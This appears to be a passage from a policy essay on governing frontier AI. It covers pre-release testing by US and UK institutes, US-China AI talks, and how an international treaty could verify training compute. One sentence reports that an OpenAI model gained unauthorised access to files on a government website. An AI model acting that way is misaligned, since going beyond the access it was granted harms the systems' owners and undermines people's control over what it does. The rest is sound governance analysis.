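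CAISI has continued to develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built the benchmark and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best got about 67% right. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it. Scale keeps the questions secret, but it is not a disinterested partner, since Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

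Public testers also lack a standard way to assess agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the problem, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator has to check each of the agent's steps, which takes far longer than marking an answer.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, or Executive Order 14409, set up the current American arrangement for reviewing models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

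The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. National security officials design classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the model meets the standard, the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

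The Federation objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they don't rely on money from developers. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes are sensible but would leave a larger gap, because the classified tests concern cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for the review.

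On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials did not release the document, the measurements or the start date. Officials have good reason to keep test questions secret, but much less reason to hide when the tests begin. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed the procedure if they don't know what it is.

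The administration has since taken a firmer tone. In October its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Companies do not have to comply unless a law requires it.

### Seventeen days without early access

AISI's agreements did little to guarantee it access to new models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it, although similar American bodies had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

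On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who explained that "they're American companies" and said the government wanted to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had also been helping to manage CAISI, the American testing body, since the spring.

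The administration lifted the block on 11 October, 17 days later by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

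Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test any model offered in Britain. Companies could then no longer lawfully refuse, but a foreign government could still object. If the US government forbade OpenAI to share a model that British law required it to share, OpenAI would have to disobey one government or keep the model out of Britain. The AI Office could face the same conflict, though the EU is a much larger market for a developer to give up.

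Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI reduce its dependence on early access to new models. It could set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, with the national accreditation service certifying the firms that meet them. It could also do more research on verifying what AI systems and their developers do. This work would be useful, but it can't fully replace early access, because an institute that saw new models only on the day of release could no longer warn anyone beforehand.

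### A scientific report and a dialogue

International bodies have even less power over developers. The most widely known produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Around 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. They describe where researchers disagree and make no policy recommendations. They also issue shorter updates between editions, since a yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly.

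The report helps governments argue from the same facts, which eases the evidence dilemma. But it comes with no power to inspect companies or demand their records. It depends largely on what developers, academics and public institutes publish, so CAISI's silence leaves every government that reads it less well informed.

A shared assessment also doesn't make governments act. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points to climate change, where scientists agree fairly clearly about the problem but action remains difficult. He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries had joined none. When the UN discussed new institutions that year, he writes, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious one. He thinks it usually takes a crisis to create a major international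 body, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Chesterman also complains that writers on global AI governance say what "we" should do without asking who has both the power and a reason to do it. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it, while states control markets, chips and the companies' legal existence.

The United States and China have the most power of any states. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the second of these the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither arrangement limits what either country may develop.

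The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. That same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry's systems, Chinese officials might have to decide within hours whether the US government had attacked them. American officials could at least use the channel to explain what had happened, though this would help only if Chinese officials believed them.

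### Koonin's three constraints

Some proposals would go much further and let an international body inspect AI development as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Koonin gives three reasons why a comprehensive agreement of this kind would fail.

Koonin's main reason is verification. Nuclear weapons require large plants, rare materials and tests that shake the ground, which inspectors can visit, count and detect. Biological weapons are easier to hide, but their makers may have to order suspicious DNA or vaccinate their own population. Koonin contends that AI leaves no such physical signature. He writes that a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) training on rented computers looks the same from outside as a weather forecast.

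National self-interest makes the problem worse. Countries signed climate agreements and then missed or revised their targets when the costs became clear. AI offers military as well as economic advantages, so countries would be more tempted to cheat. Koonin adds that democracies would comply publicly, while an authoritarian government could treat compliance as optional.

The benefits of AI would also weaken political support for limiting it. Most countries can give up nuclear weapons with little effect that their citizens would notice, but limits on AI might delay better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher harvests, and Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose them.

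### What a large training run gives away

Koonin's claim about physical signatures holds for training runs the size of his example, which an inspector would have great trouble spotting from outside. Training a model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens it processes. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold and about a sixteenth of the American ones.

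By contrast, training a model at the American threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 30,000 American homes. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that electricity meters can reveal such facilities and that infrared images can show the heat from undeclared ones.

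Finding a data centre is much easier than knowing what it does. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measures such as power use and network traffic, but the data centres' operators were not trying to fool them. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for detection based on power alone. Koonin is therefore right that inspectors can't yet tell from outside whether a large site is training a model or forecasting the weather, but wrong that they would have nothing to inspect, since they could visit the site and ask for an account of its work.

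*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an account would have to show. A state must prove that its declared models came from the training it describes and that they pass the agreed tests. Inspectors must also check that known data centres did no undeclared work and that no hidden ones exist.

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by checking whether a site's declared jobs add up to the total number of operations its chips can perform. A site with 20,000 chips of the kind described above can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors can estimate the total only to within 10%, the operator could hide 2 × 10^24 operations a month. At that rate, one site would take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, but a government that could split one training run across ten such sites would need only about five months.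 Small errors therefore become serious when a country has many data centres.

### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues describe a verification scheme with six largely independent sources of evidence that a state is complying. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
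| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state watches the others by its own means | Already familiar, but other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record data passing between chips | Needs research, suitable devices and secure places to analyse the data |
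| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work matches actual activity | Needs better analysis and protection against tampering |
| Features built into chips | Chips keep secure traces of what they have run | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

The layers, like a developer's combined safeguards, help most if they fail independently, but a government skilled at secrecy might defeat several at once.

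The layers that could start soonest, such as whistleblowing, work least well in authoritarian states, where they matter most. An engineer in California can take a concern to a journalist or a court, but an engineer in an authoritarian state may risk prison for doing so. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from these governments, but Koonin's point about unequal compliance is strongest here. The technical layers could reduce that inequality because a meter doesn't depend on anyone taking a personal risk.

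Chips that count their own operations are still years away. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and software can access them too easily for them to prevent cheating. One proposal would place 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each allowing only as many operations as a licence permits. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough use. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034.

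Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, and rules requiring those companies to verify their customers' identities need only modest work. Both suit domestic law, where the cloud company cooperates, but neither would settle a dispute between the United States and China. Hardware controls are also practical only while few companies can make advanced chips, so the opportunity to use them may pass.

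Inspections could expose trade secrets, and a chip that can be switched off remotely would give great power to whoever controls the switch. Baker and colleagues propose that several parties approve any enforcement action. Their study is an early working paper without formal peer review, and it leaves open which technical rules would make AI safer. An inspectorate could confirm that every country had run the agreed tests and still miss a danger that the tests don't measure.

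### What states might agree to check

Better verification would address only part of the self-interest problem. It can reassure a government that wants to comply but fears its rival is cheating, but it can't persuade one that wants to win the race. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful than Koonin because rival powers have cooperated against extreme shared dangers before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The IAEA can't force a state to obey. It reports violations, and other governments decide how to respond.

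The beneficial uses of AI are a strong argument against halting development but a much weaker one against inspection. Baker and colleagues consider a rule requiring developers to test whether frontier models could help with weapons of mass destruction before deploying them widely. Few farmers would campaign against such a rule, and a hospital could keep using a diagnostic model under it.

Koonin supports narrow agreements on autonomous weapons, on AI for designing biological or chemical weapons, and on attacks against nuclear command systems. These have more political appeal than general limits on development, but they may be harder to verify. A specialised biological model can be far smaller than a frontier model, so inspectors who count chips might miss it. His template is the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which works because someone has to make a physical product, but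 it doesn't reveal who trained the model that designed the sequence.

An incident register like the one the 400 scientists requested would be easier to start, since countries could share reports without opening their data centres. States could also declare their largest data centres and let foreign inspectors visit a few as a trial. Baker and colleagues want AI institutes to help fund the missing research and take part in such trials. AISI would be a good candidate because it has the technical staff and belongs to neither superpower, though it became clear in September how much it depends on one of them.
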